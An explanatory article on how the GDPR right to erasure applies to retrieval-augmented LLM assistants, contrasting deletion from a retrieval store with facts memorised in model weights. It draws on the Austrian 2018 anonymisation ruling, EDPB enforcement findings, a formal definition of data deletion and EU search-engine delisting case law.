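# Deleting entries from an LLM's retrieval store and the GDPR right to erasure

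## How a retrieval-based system holds facts about a person, and what Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right to have organisations erase the personal data they hold about them. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, make that right harder to apply because an assistant can hold the same fact in two places. Many assistants answer from an external collection of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The operator, meaning whoever runs the assistant, can delete a person's entries from that collection much as from any other database. But the language model that writes the answers is a separate component. Its developer trained it on a large body of text that may have contained the same facts, and the model may still produce them after the deletion.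 It is then unclear whether the operator has erased the data or only hidden them. No court appears to have ruled on that question as of December 2026, so any answer has to draw on rulings on related problems, regulators' guidance and experiments.

Suppose Anna has left a company that uses an internal assistant, and she asks the company to erase what the assistant holds about her. The assistant's document collection includes a note from her HR file, in which her manager described a quarrel with a colleague. The note never left the company, so it exists only in that collection. The collection also includes a newspaper article about her dismissal. That article was on the open web when the developer gathered text to train the model. The company now deletes both documents. This probably removes the note's contents from the assistant, with some exceptions described below, but the model may still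 hold the fact of her dismissal from its training.

### From a document to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name. It describes a system that combines two kinds of memory, and most of Anna's case depends on the difference between them. The "parametric" memory is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. The "non-parametric" memory is a searchable index of text, which people can read and edit.

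Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Cutting at a fixed length is fast but can split a thought in half. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes newer methods that cut at natural breaks in meaning. It also notes that fixed-length chunks usually overlap a little. The manager's note might therefore be in one chunk, or parts of it might be in two.

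A second, usually smaller model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists. The system saves these lists in a vector database. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance on RAG from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, the database can store each chunk's text next to its embedding, or only a link back to the text. Either way, Anna's note now exists at least twice, in the original HR document and as a list of numbers derived from it.

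The system may also hold a fact about a person in other forms. Tang and colleagues describe systems that write hypothetical questions for each document and index those too, so that a user's question has something similar to match. Other systems group related chunks and have a model summarise each group. Others extract people and relationships into a graph, in which Anna might become a node with a link to her manager. The retrieval store includes the reference documents, chunks, embeddings, index and whatever the system derived from them.

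When a user types "Why did Anna leave?", the same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and a search component called the retriever looks for the chunks whose lists are closest to it. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe the standard version, in which the retriever fetches the *k* most similar chunks, where the designer chooses *k*, and the system adds their text to the prompt. The base model, which is the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question and the chunks together.

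One of the two formulas in Lewis and colleagues' paper makes the division of labour visible. In slightly condensed form it is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_{\eta}(z \mid x)\; p_{\theta}(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $z$ one of the retrieved chunks. The first factor is the retriever's score for the chunk, which grows with the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the chunk. The second is the probability that the base model, with weights $\theta$, writes $y$ given the question and the chunk. (Most current systems put all the chunks into a single prompt instead of summing over them, but the parts are the same.) Deleting Anna's note removes one possible $z$ from the sum but doesn't change $\theta$, which appears in every remaining term. A plain top-*k* search still returns *k* chunks, so the next most similar chunk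 replaces the deleted one. The model then gets the question about Anna together with text that doesn't answer it, and anything it writes about her must come from that text, come from its weights or be made up.

### Why retrieval leaves the weights alone, and how training fills them

Generating an answer uses the model's weights but does not change them; only training does. The Datenschutzkonferenz notes that a RAG system assembles the extended prompt afresh for each question, and that this prompt does not change the LLM. *MeMo* (2026), a paper on ways of giving models new knowledge, also classes RAG among the methods that avoid parameter updates entirely. The base model is therefore unchanged after the assistant tells someone about Anna's quarrel. The company may have kept a log of the conversation, but that would be a separate copy of the information, stored in another database.

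In some retrieval-based systems, information from stored documents can also enter the model's weights, so deleting the stored entry may not fully satisfy an erasure request. In the original 2020 system, Lewis and colleagues trained the generator further while it was using retrieved passages, so those passages could influence its weights. The default design today uses a frozen model, but Tang and colleagues also describe a rarer "parametric" family, in which the system trains a small set of weight changes for each document and merges them into the model when it retrieves that document. In such a system, Anna's note would survive in the weight changes until someone deleted those as well. The same problem arises if the company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own files. Anna's example assumes a frozen model and no fine-tuning, so the base model receives her note only in prompts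 and its weights cannot contain it.

The newspaper report on Anna is different because it may have been in the LLM's training data. A developer trains an LLM by having it predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, then adjusting the weights slightly so that the actual next token becomes more probable. After this is repeated over trillions of words, perhaps including many copies of the report, the words "Anna was dismissed because" may have a highly probable continuation. This is usually called memorisation, meaning that training has encoded particular content in the weights such that the model can reproduce it. Not every text is memorised, and a single short report in a local paper may leave nothing that anyone could extract. When a report is memorised, there is no row or file with Anna's name on it. The model also uses the weights that encode the report for countless unrelated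 sentences, so nobody can delete it the way one deletes a chunk.

In an early example, Lewis and colleagues gave their base model the words "The Sun" without any retrieved document, and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. They concluded that the title was stored in the model's parameters and that retrieved text had helped the model produce it.

The researchers also measured roughly how much the system's answers depend on each of the two memories. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one, using an index of Wikipedia from either 2016 or 2018. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong index, it named 12% and 4%. The answers therefore came mostly from the store, and replacing it changed them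 without any retraining. This is encouraging for Anna, but the researchers replaced text, so the model could still retrieve a competing answer, whereas Anna's employer deletes text without replacing it. A second result is closer to her situation. On a standard set of search questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the right answer. The base model had only 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and neither result is a good guide to how often a present-day model would recall a former employee.

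It is also hard to tell from an answer whether it came from the retrieval store or from the model itself. Tang and colleagues point out that a citation may only supply a source for something the model could have produced anyway, and they recommend comparing answers with and without the retrieved evidence. Some systems skip the search when a routing step classifies a question as one the model can answer unaided. The Datenschutzkonferenz concedes in a footnote that factual knowledge from the LLM can enter the output unintentionally, even in a system designed to use the model only for language. So even if the company's assistant had cited the newspaper article every time before the deletion, the company could not have known from the citations whether the answers depended on the article.

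### What counts as personal data, and as processing

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name is enough to identify someone, and so is a combination of details that points to one individual. The manager's note plainly qualifies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national supervisory authorities agree common positions, uses an employee record as an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The newspaper report also qualifies, since the definition contains no exception for facts that are already public.

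Article 4(2) defines processing as any operation on personal data, and its examples include recording, structuring, storage, adaptation, retrieval, use, disclosure, restriction, and "erasure or destruction". Most of the RAG pipeline fits this definition: cutting up the HR file is structuring, the search is retrieval, and an answer that mentions the quarrel discloses it. Storage matters most here, because a company that keeps Anna's note on a disk where no search will ever find it is still processing her data. It therefore makes a difference whether a deletion removes the data or only stops the assistant from showing them. The second outcome can be called concealment, a label for analysis with no legal standing. The system no longer displays the data, but someone could still obtain them from something the controller holds.

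The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Recital 26 (recitals explain a law's purpose but are not themselves rules) describes this as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, including data that used to be personal but no longer allow identification. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, either by the controller "or by another person", according to the wording reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*. Cost is one of the objective factors in judging which means are reasonably likely. The EDPB reduces the test to whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data are anonymous. The answer can differ from one holder to the next.

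Regulators still dispute whether a model's weights pass or fail that test. The definition still applies but may change, since EU institutions are negotiating amendments to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 would keep the existing definition, and that talks with the other institutions were still to come.

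### When Anna can demand erasure

The right binds the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. For the retrieval store that is Anna's employer. The controller must erase "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds in Article 17(1) applies:

- it no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or processed them;
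- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal ground supports it;
- the person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, or the person objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them;
- the controller collected the data from a child in connection with an online service.

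Anna's best argument is probably the first ground, because a company has little need for an account of a quarrel between two colleagues once one of them has left. She can also use the fourth if the company should never have put HR files into an assistant that all staff can query. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (February 2026) lists a case then pending before the EU's Court of Justice, *Darashev*, about how these two grounds apply to data added to an employee's file.

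The same report stresses that the right is not absolute. Article 17(3) removes it only to the extent that the processing is necessary for one of the following: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority; public health; archiving, research or statistics, where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it; or legal claims. If Anna is suing over her dismissal, her former employer may keep the documents it needs to defend itself. It doesn't obviously follow that it may keep them in an assistant that any employee can question, though that is a reading of the text and not a ruling. The newspaper has a strong claim to the freedom of expression exception for its press report, while the employer's claim looks much weaker and the developer's is uncertain. The simplest way to isolate the technical question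 is to assume that Anna has a valid ground for erasure and that no exception applies.

Article 12 gives the controller one month to tell Anna what it has done, with an extension of up to two further months if the request is complex or there are many requests. If the controller refuses, it must explain why within the first month and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. Under Article 11, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply if the controller can show that it is unable to identify the person in its data. They apply again if the person supplies information that makes identification possible. A developer might rely on this exception for weights in which it cannot locate anybody. Anna would presumably respond by sending her name, the article and a prompt that makes the model repeat it.

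### An obligation without a definition

Article 4 defines 26 terms, but erasure is not one of them. Article 17 does not specify what the controller must do to the data or what state the data must be in afterwards. The phrase "erasure or destruction" in Article 4(2) is only weak evidence that the two differ, as some readers infer, because the same list pairs "adaptation or alteration", which are close to synonyms. Case law and regulators determine which methods are accepted as erasure.

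Comparing erasure with the neighbouring rights helps more. Article 16 gives Anna a right to rectification, which means the controller corrects inaccurate data or completes incomplete data but keeps the record. If the newspaper had got the reason for her dismissal wrong, rectification might serve her better than deletion. The company could put a corrected account in the store, and the assistant would then have accurate text to counter whatever the base model learned in training. The experiment with the world leaders suggests that the assistant would usually follow that text, but the Datenschutzkonferenz warns that some models tend to repeat their training data when the two conflict.

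Restriction under Article 18 is a more telling comparison. Article 4(3) defines it as marking stored data to limit their future processing. The controller keeps the data but may otherwise use them only in narrow circumstances, such as with the person's consent or for legal claims. A person can ask for restriction in four situations: while the controller checks data whose accuracy she contests, while it weighs her objection, when it no longer needs the data but she needs them for a legal claim, and when the processing is unlawful but she opposes erasure and chooses restriction instead. The GDPR therefore treats keeping data without using them as a separate right from erasure, with its own conditions. An employer who answers Anna's erasure request by flagging her note so that searches skip it has given her something very like restriction when she asked for erasure. This argument relies on the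 structure of the law, but it is fairly strong, and it applies most directly to the store. It fits the weights less well, because any data there remain in place without anyone having marked them.

Whether the company has erased Anna's data therefore depends on the answers to three questions, which apply equally to a court ruling, a complaint or a laboratory result.

1. **What remains?** This is a technical matter. After the company deletes the two documents, there may be leftover chunks, embeddings, summaries or logs in the store, and there may be a memorised version of the press report in the weights.
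2. **Who controls it?** If the company rents access to a model over the internet, it has no copy of the weights and no means of changing them. If it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it does have a copy, though it played no part in the training and may not know what is inside.
3. **Is it personal data?** A leftover chunk with Anna's name in it is. For an embedding or a set of weights the answer depends on what someone could get out of it, by what means, and perhaps on who is holding it. If the weights contain no personal data, Article 17 does not reach them, although an answer that reports Anna's dismissal would still be personal data from the moment the model wrote it.

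## What counts as erasure: the Austrian ruling of 2018 and the European review of 2025

On 5 December 2018, about six months after the GDPR began to apply, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, ruled on whether a company can erase personal data without destroying them (DSB-D123.270/0009-DSB/2018). A man had asked an insurer to delete everything it held about him. The insurer deleted some of his data and anonymised the rest, and he complained that he had asked for more than that. The authority dismissed his complaint. The decision is only one national authority's view, but it addresses what a controller may keep after erasure, which the regulation does not specify.

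### The insurer's dummy customer

The Datenschutzbehörde's annual report, *Datenschutzbericht 2018*, summarises the case in three paragraphs and records that the decision became final. Accounts by three law firms, LHR's *GDPR*, Wolf Theiss' *Austrian GDPR-tracker* and DORDA's *Austria*, give more of the facts but disagree about who the man was. DORDA describes someone who had applied for a policy online, while LHR and Wolf Theiss describe a former customer, who would have left a contract history.

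According to LHR, the insurer deleted the man's enquiry, the offer it had prepared, his email address and his phone number. It then manually replaced his name and address with those of "Max Mustermann", the German equivalent of John Doe, but gave this dummy customer the same gender and date of birth. It merged the old record into the dummy one and removed the man from the history in its electronic file. It kept information about his past insurance contracts and told him that it would not destroy everything until March 2019. DORDA adds that the insurer blamed dependencies between its IT systems.

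The man argued that real deletion takes priority over anonymisation, and that someone might one day reverse the anonymisation. The authority relied in part on a weak textual argument. Because Article 4(2) says "erasure or destruction", the authority reasoned that the two differ, that erasure need not end in destruction, and that the controller may choose the method.

The authority's other argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the first. Anonymous information falls outside the GDPR, so Article 17 no longer applies once a controller has removed the link to the person. The data protection website datenrecht.ch reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a company may obtain anonymous data from elsewhere, so it would be contradictory to forbid it from making the same data out of its own records. This comparison holds only if the result really is anonymous. A company that anonymises its own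 records may still have the old names in a log, an email or an employee's memory, while a buyer of anonymous statistics never had them.

The authority therefore set a strict standard under which neither the controller nor a third party may be able to restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. In the passage that datenrecht.ch quotes, it also adopted a statement by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, that data are anonymous only if the controller aggregates them so far that nobody can identify individual events.

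It is hard to see how the insurer met that standard, because a dummy record with one man's gender, date of birth and contracts is still about him. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, so an insurer with half a million customers would average eight or nine people per combination, and the start date of a single policy could pick out one of them. Wolf Theiss says the remaining customer relationship had no content, in which case there was little to link back to him. If LHR is right that contract information survived, the authority seems to have applied its strict standard leniently.

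The insurer had to prove what it had done. It explained each step and submitted screenshots, which according to DORDA covered the log files connected with the anonymisation. Wolf Theiss warns that such logs are hidden data that may still link a dummy record to a real person.

The authority responded to the man's worry about the future by holding that erasure need not be completely irreversible. The original erasure remains sufficient even if new technology later makes it possible to reconstruct the data. All three firms report this holding, and controllers have reason to welcome it, since they can't guarantee that future software will be unable to reconstruct the data. But if someone could later identify the man by means reasonably likely to be used, the data would again be personal data under the GDPR's ordinary definition, and he could presumably make a new request.

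LHR and Wolf Theiss also warn that blocking access to data does not erase them. Wolf Theiss gives the example of reorganising a database so that nobody can look up the person directly. That advice is relevant to soft deletion, where the system marks a record as deleted but keeps it on disk. It also suggests that replacing "Anna" with "Employee X" in her manager's note would probably not count as erasure, because colleagues who remember the quarrel could restore her name without any effort. If her employer added the episode to a yearly count of workplace disputes and deleted the note, that would probably count, provided the company is large enough for the count to cover more than one quarrel.

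### Destruction in the *Nowak* judgment

A year before the Austrian decision, the EU's Court of Justice had used the stronger word "destroyed" for erasure. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 20 December 2017), a candidate who had failed an accountancy exam wanted access to his script, and the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), which also lists the *Darashev* case, points to paragraph 55 of the judgment, where the Court treats erasing exam scripts as destroying them.

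*Nowak* is some evidence that the Court would expect destruction. That appears to contradict the Austrian authority, and a judgment of the Court outranks a national authority's decision. *Nowak* doesn't settle the matter, though, because the case was about access under the directive that preceded the GDPR, and nobody had asked the Court whether anonymisation would be enough. Destruction is also the obvious way to erase an exam script, since the answers and the handwriting are the candidate's own and little would be left after removing everything that relates to him. An insurer's table of contracts, by contrast, can still be useful to the insurer without the names.

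The EDPB does not resolve this tension either. It cites *Nowak* in a footnote to its finding that many controllers anonymise data instead of deleting them.

### What the coordinated review found

The report comes from a joint exercise in 2025, in which 32 supervisory authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests. They agreed on a questionnaire, translated it into twenty languages and received answers from 764 controllers, including 431 in the public sector and 325 in the private sector. Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 did fact-finding. The EDPB adopted the report on 10 February 2026 and announced the results on 18 February.

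The answers show what some organisations say they do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common any practice is. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten replied. Replying was voluntary in some countries and compulsory in others, and some authorities reworded or dropped questions. The EDPB suggests that some controllers stayed silent because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation, which would make the sample look better than controllers as a whole. Most of those who replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The report's recommendations are not binding, and none of the seven recurring problems it identifies concerns AI models.

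Within those limits, the findings on anonymisation show how the Austrian approach can go wrong in practice. Controllers often anonymise data to keep it for statistics, or because their IT systems make deletion awkward. Several authorities found that controllers were unsure what anonymisation requires, legally or technically. Some had applied only partial masking or basic pseudonymisation, which replaces a real name with a code or invented name that someone can still link to it. The EDPB states that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Larger organisations did not always do better, as some used weak masking while some mid-sized ones used strong methods.

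The EDPB comes close to saying that proper anonymisation counts as erasure, but never states it outright. It objects to ineffective techniques, not to anonymisation itself. It proposes guidance to help controllers ensure that nobody can link the data to a person any longer, and one of the good practices it lists ends with data that are "deleted or fully anonymised". The EDPB seems to accept the Austrian principle but doubt that many controllers can carry it out. By that standard, the Max Mustermann record looks uncomfortably close to partial masking.

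Another finding bears more closely on the distinction between erasure and concealment. Some controllers believed they had complied with an erasure request by letting people delete their account, profile or mobile app, even though the user account and other personal data stayed in internal systems. The EDPB considers that this confusion undermines the right to erasure. Others failed to comply because they didn't know where to look for the data. One thought requests didn't cover personal data in emails, and many left out back-ups without giving a reason.

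### Back-ups

Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, the only place where the EDPB openly tolerates leftover personal data. Organisations keep back-ups so they can restore their systems intact after, say, a ransomware attack, and the EDPB accepts that editing one may not always be advisable. In that case, the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, to any system it restores. If Anna's employer deletes her note on Monday and restores Sunday's copy of the assistant's database on Friday, the note comes back unless someone repeats the deletion.

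The company needs some record of her request to do that, but the record can create a problem of its own. In another case from the Datenschutzbehörde's 2018 report, a controller granted an erasure request but saved the person's name, date of birth and current address again in the process, supposedly for documentation and future contact. The authority upheld the complaint. The two positions are compatible if the company keeps as little as possible, for example the identifier of the deleted document rather than a new profile of Anna.

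It is unclear how long the old copy may survive. The EDPB gives no maximum and says only that it may issue guidance. Some controllers wait for the next back-up to overwrite the copy, for instance after a month. One uses a tool that moves a person's data to a separate system that employees cannot access, then permanently erases the data a month later. Others replace the data in the back-up with random characters, which the EDPB lists as a good practice. But one authority found controllers deleting data in increments over such long periods that it could not tell whether they were acting "without undue delay", as Article 17 requires.

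The base model's weights are only weakly comparable to a back-up, though both are hard to edit. A back-up sits unused until something breaks, a later copy eventually replaces it, and the company can repeat the deletion after a restore. An assistant uses its weights for every answer and will keep doing so, with no fixed end date, until someone replaces the model.

### A test that compares two worlds

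Neither the Austrian authority nor the EDPB offers a general way to check whether a deletion has worked, but cryptographers have tried to supply one. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) starts from the idea that a deletion should leave no trace. Removing a file may not be enough, because if a server stores files next to one another, the gap can reveal how large the deleted file was and perhaps whose it was.

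Their definition compares two imagined worlds. In the real world, a person sends data to a collector and later asks it to delete them. In the ideal world, the same person stays silent throughout, and everyone else behaves as before. Let $S$ stand for everything in the collector's memory after the deletion, and $O$ for what the outside world has received from the collector. The deletion succeeds if

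$$(S_{\text{real}},\, O_{\text{real}}) \;\approx\; (S_{\text{ideal}},\, O_{\text{ideal}})$$

where $\approx$ means that the two pairs have the same probability distribution, or very nearly the same. The definition compares distributions because many programs use randomness. Two training runs on identical text can produce different weights, so a mere difference between two sets of weights would prove nothing.

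The definition also compares $S$ and $O$ jointly. Suppose a system scrambles a record with a random key, sends out the scrambled version and keeps the key. Each looks random on its own, but anyone who has both can recover the original. Checking memory and outputs separately would miss this.

Concealment is not a term that Garg and colleagues use, but their notation makes it easy to express:

$$O_{\text{real}} \approx O_{\text{ideal}} \quad\text{but}\quad S_{\text{real}} \not\approx S_{\text{ideal}}$$

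Data is concealed when outsiders see what they would have seen if the collector had never received it, but the collector's memory $S$ is different in a way that allows someone to recover the data. A log entry reading "one document deleted" would change $S$ without hiding anything about Anna, so a mismatch in memory is a reason to look further but doesn't prove concealment.

The definition needs adjusting before it fits an office assistant, because $O$ covers the whole history, including everything the collector communicated before the request. If the assistant told one colleague about Anna's quarrel last spring, no later deletion could pass. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this mixes deletion with privacy, and offer a definition of deletion alone. One way to satisfy their definition is to use "history-independent" data structures,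 whose layout in memory does not reveal the order of past operations. Adding Anna's note and then removing it would leave the same layout as never adding it. For Anna's case, it is simplest to keep the comparison of two worlds but count only outputs after the deletion.

The system's memory is $S = (D, \theta)$, where $D$ is the documents that remain in the store, along with everything the system derived from them, and $\theta$ is the weights. The base model never trained on the manager's note. If the company removes the note and every copy and derivative of it, the note is gone, and both $S$ and the outputs are the same as if it had never been stored. If the company only flags the note so that searches skip it, the outputs are the same but the memory still contains the text.

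The newspaper article is harder, because the answer depends on whether $S$ includes the model's weights. It does if the company runs the model on its own servers. In the real world the weights are $\theta_{\text{with}}$, because the training text included the article, but the ideal world requires $\theta_{\text{without}}$. Deleting the article from the store doesn't change the weights. If the model memorised the article, the assistant may still tell people about the dismissal, in which case the deletion has not even concealed it. If the company instead rents access to a developer's model, the weights are part of the outside world. The developer trained on the article whether or not the company ever stored a copy, so both worlds contain $\theta_{\text{with}}$. The company therefore passes the test, even though its assistant may give the same answer as before.

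| What the company does | Memory matches? | Later outputs match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the note and everything derived from it | Yes | Yes | Erasure |
| Flags the note so that searches skip it | No | Yes | Concealment |
| Removes the article; its own copy of the model has memorised it | No | No | The assistant can still disclose it |
| Does the same and adds a filter that makes the assistant answer as if it knew nothing | No | Yes | Concealment |
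| Removes the article; the developer holds the model that memorised it | Yes | Yes | Erasure by the company, not by the developer |

Someone has to specify which collector the test examines and what data that collector received. No formula can supply this information, so the last row does not show a flaw in the mathematics. In legal terms, someone has to determine who controls the weights.

### Where the law differs from the test

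Garg and colleagues present their definition as one possible reading of the law and note that it is stricter than the GDPR in some respects. The Austrian insurer would clearly have failed it, because an insurer that had never heard of the man would have no Max Mustermann record with his date of birth. The law accepts what is left after deletion if it is no longer personal data. A single article might shift a model's weights very slightly without leaving anything that anyone could extract. A strict comparison could still detect that shift, but Article 17 would apply only if personal data remained. How regulators apply the anonymity test to models is a separate dispute.

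The law also allows traces of the deletion itself to remain. The EDPB recommends that controllers be able to demonstrate an erasure, and it praises systems that automatically record it. If erasure had to leave no trace, such a record would count against the controller.

Garg and colleagues overstate the rule, however, when they write that the GDPR requires a controller to delete the data but not what it has derived from them. They rely on Article 7, under which withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. That protects the controller from blame for what it did before the withdrawal, but does not give it general permission to keep the results. If a summary of the manager's note still identifies Anna, it relates to her just as the note does, so it is also personal data. Garg and colleagues themselves point out that processed data can encode most of the original, as when models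 memorise their training data.

Their definition also assumes that the collector has decided to honour the request, but the law sometimes lets it refuse, and Anna's employer might be able to refuse hers. In November 2018 the Datenschutzbehörde allowed an employer to keep a note in a former employee's personnel file recording that it would not agree to rehire him. The employer planned to delete the note three years after he left, and the authority found that the employer's interest in documentation outweighed his interests. Anna's manager wrote about a quarrel, not about rehiring, but her employer could still cite the decision to justify keeping the original in the HR file while removing the copy from the retrieval store.

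In other respects, the law requires more than the formal model, in which people ask the collector to delete all the data they sent and nothing else. Anna sent neither document, but Article 17 covers both because they are about her. To apply the test here, we have to treat the silent person in the ideal world as whoever supplied the documents.

Garg and colleagues' model also assumes that the collector is honest. They do not try to show how a collector could prove a deletion to the person who requested it, which they explain is impossible in general because a dishonest collector could always keep a secret copy. A supervisory authority cannot assume honesty, so it asks for evidence, such as the insurer's screenshots in the Austrian case. An inspector can at least search a document store's disks and logs, but the most direct way to check a set of weights is to ask the language model about Anna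 in as many ways as possible. This can reveal a fact that remains but cannot fully prove its removal.

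## Search-engine delisting: removing a result while the source stays online

When someone wins a delisting (or de-referencing) request against Google, Google stops showing a page in searches on that person's name, but the page stays online and in Google's index. The Austrian authority's standard would not let an insurer do something close to this, keeping a man's name on file and only stopping its staff from looking him up. Delisting rests on the same right to erasure, and it is the strongest precedent for an operator who wants to argue that removing a person's entries from a retrieval store is enough.

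### Why the newspaper could keep the page

A Google search for Mario Costeja González's name returned two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* announcing a property auction to recover his social security debts. The proceedings against him had ended years earlier. He complained to Spain's data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google. The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because it had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision in court, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Google Spain and Google* (C-131/12, 13 May 2014).

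The Court held that a search engine processes personal data when it collects, records, organises, stores and discloses them, even if the data were already public. It rejected Google's argument that its software does not process personal data because it treats all information on the web alike. Google decides why and how its search engine processes personal data, so the Court held that it is the controller of its own search engine, though not of the newspaper's website. The Court rejected Google's argument that it could not be the controller of data it neither knew about nor controlled.

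Google also argued that people should take their requests to the publisher, who had made the information public and could remove it most effectively. The Court disagreed because a search engine's processing is separate from the publisher's and adds to its effect. Anyone who searches for a name gets a "structured overview" of what the internet holds about that person, and can build a profile from information that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. This may intrude on the person's privacy more than the page itself does. A newspaper may also be able to rely on the special rules for journalism, which a search engine apparently cannot do. The Court added that people would get little protection if they first had to persuade every publisher to delete, because other sites can easily copy a page and some of their owners are outside the reach of EU law.

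Google therefore had to remove links from the results for a person's name if the conditions for erasure or objection were met, even where the page was lawful, true and still online. The person did not have to show harm. As a rule, the person's rights outweighed both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching that name, though a role in public life could reverse that. The notices about Costeja González were 16 years old, and the Court saw no particular reason for the public to find them under his name, but it left the Spanish court to confirm this.

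In one passage of its 2014 judgment, the Court wrote that the information and links in the list of results "must be erased". An operator could cite this as a case where erasing something from a list was enough. The Court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that offered "rectification, erasure or blocking" in a single provision, whereas the GDPR gives correction, erasure and restriction an article each. The Court has since held that delisting is now based on Article 17, which covers erasure, so it is hard to argue that the 2014 remedy was really blocking and belongs today under Article 18, which covers restriction.

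### Balancing and territory

The Court developed the right in two French cases on 24 September 2019. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), four people had asked Google to delist pages containing sensitive information. Investigators had questioned one of them about the funding of a political party. A court order had cleared him in 2010, but most of the articles dated from the start of the investigation and didn't mention this. Another had a seven-year sentence for sexually assaulting children.

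The law bans most processing of data about matters such as religion and sex life, and tightly restricts processing of data about crimes. If a search engine had to check for such data in advance, it could hardly index the web. The Court held that these rules apply to search engines, but only to the way they list pages, and only once someone makes a request. Google is responsible for showing the link under a person's name, but not for the data being on someone else's page. When it receives a request about sensitive data, it must delist the link unless the link is "strictly necessary" for the freedom of information of people who might search for it.

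Even when Google may keep a link to an old report of criminal proceedings, it must rank pages showing the current legal position first. An assistant could do something similar. If a tribunal later found Anna's dismissal unfair, her former employer could add the ruling to the store and rank it above the newspaper article. This would be closer to rectification than to erasure, but it might serve her better than deleting the article and leaving the base model's version uncorrected.

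The GDPR has also made it easier to get a result delisted. Under the directive, people who objected had to show compelling grounds. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from June, explains that the presumption is now in their favour, so the search engine must justify keeping the result. The search engine must also consider each request properly. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that an Italian court gave Google until 15 November 2026 to change its procedure because its standardised, automated replies did not comply with Articles 17 and 21.

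The other 2019 case, *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17), concerned how widely a search engine must delist a result. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had told Google to delist on every version of its search engine, but Google did so only on the versions for EU countries. It later offered to hide the results from anyone whose internet address appeared to be in the requester's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL found this insufficient and imposed a penalty of €100,000. The Court held that EU law requires delisting across all member states, but not worldwide. The search engine must also take measures that prevent users in those states from reaching the links through a name search or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them. A national authority may still order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved.

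All versions of Google's search engine drew on common databases and a common index, which matters more for retrieval systems than the geography of the case. Google could therefore comply with Article 17 in Paris while showing the same link, from the same index, to someone in New York. In the terms used for Anna's case, this is concealment. But the Court limited the duty because other countries balance privacy against information differently, and because EU lawmakers had not chosen to impose their own balance abroad. It did not discuss what a controller must do to data to erase them.

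### What stays in the index and the cache

In a November 2014 press release, the Article 29 Working Party read *Google Spain* as not requiring a search engine to delete the link from its indexes altogether (WP29, 2014). It said the information would "always" remain accessible through other search terms or at the source.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) keep that rule but allow exceptions. The EDPB states that delisting does not completely erase the personal data, which remain on the source website and in the search engine's index and cache (its saved copy of pages). An example in the same paragraph is a little careless in describing a link as "delisted from the search engine's index", but a later passage makes clear that the information stays in the index and that users can retrieve it with other search terms. The 2026 factsheet describes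 delisting in the same way. In one of its examples, which resembles Anna's situation, a company website still lists someone as an employee ten years after they left. The search engine should delist that page, but it has no duty to make the company correct it.

In paragraph 10, the EDPB warns that search engines are not generally exempt from the duty to erase fully. In "exceptional cases" they must remove data from the index or cache itself. The only example concerns robots.txt, a file in which a website's publisher tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. A search engine that stopped respecting such requests would have to erase the page's web address completely, not just hide it from name searches.

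The EDPB doesn't explain why this case is different. The likely reason is that the publisher objected to any indexing of the page, while Costeja González objected only to the results for searches of his name. After delisting, Google's entry for the auction notice still had a legitimate use, for example for someone researching property auctions in the 1990s.

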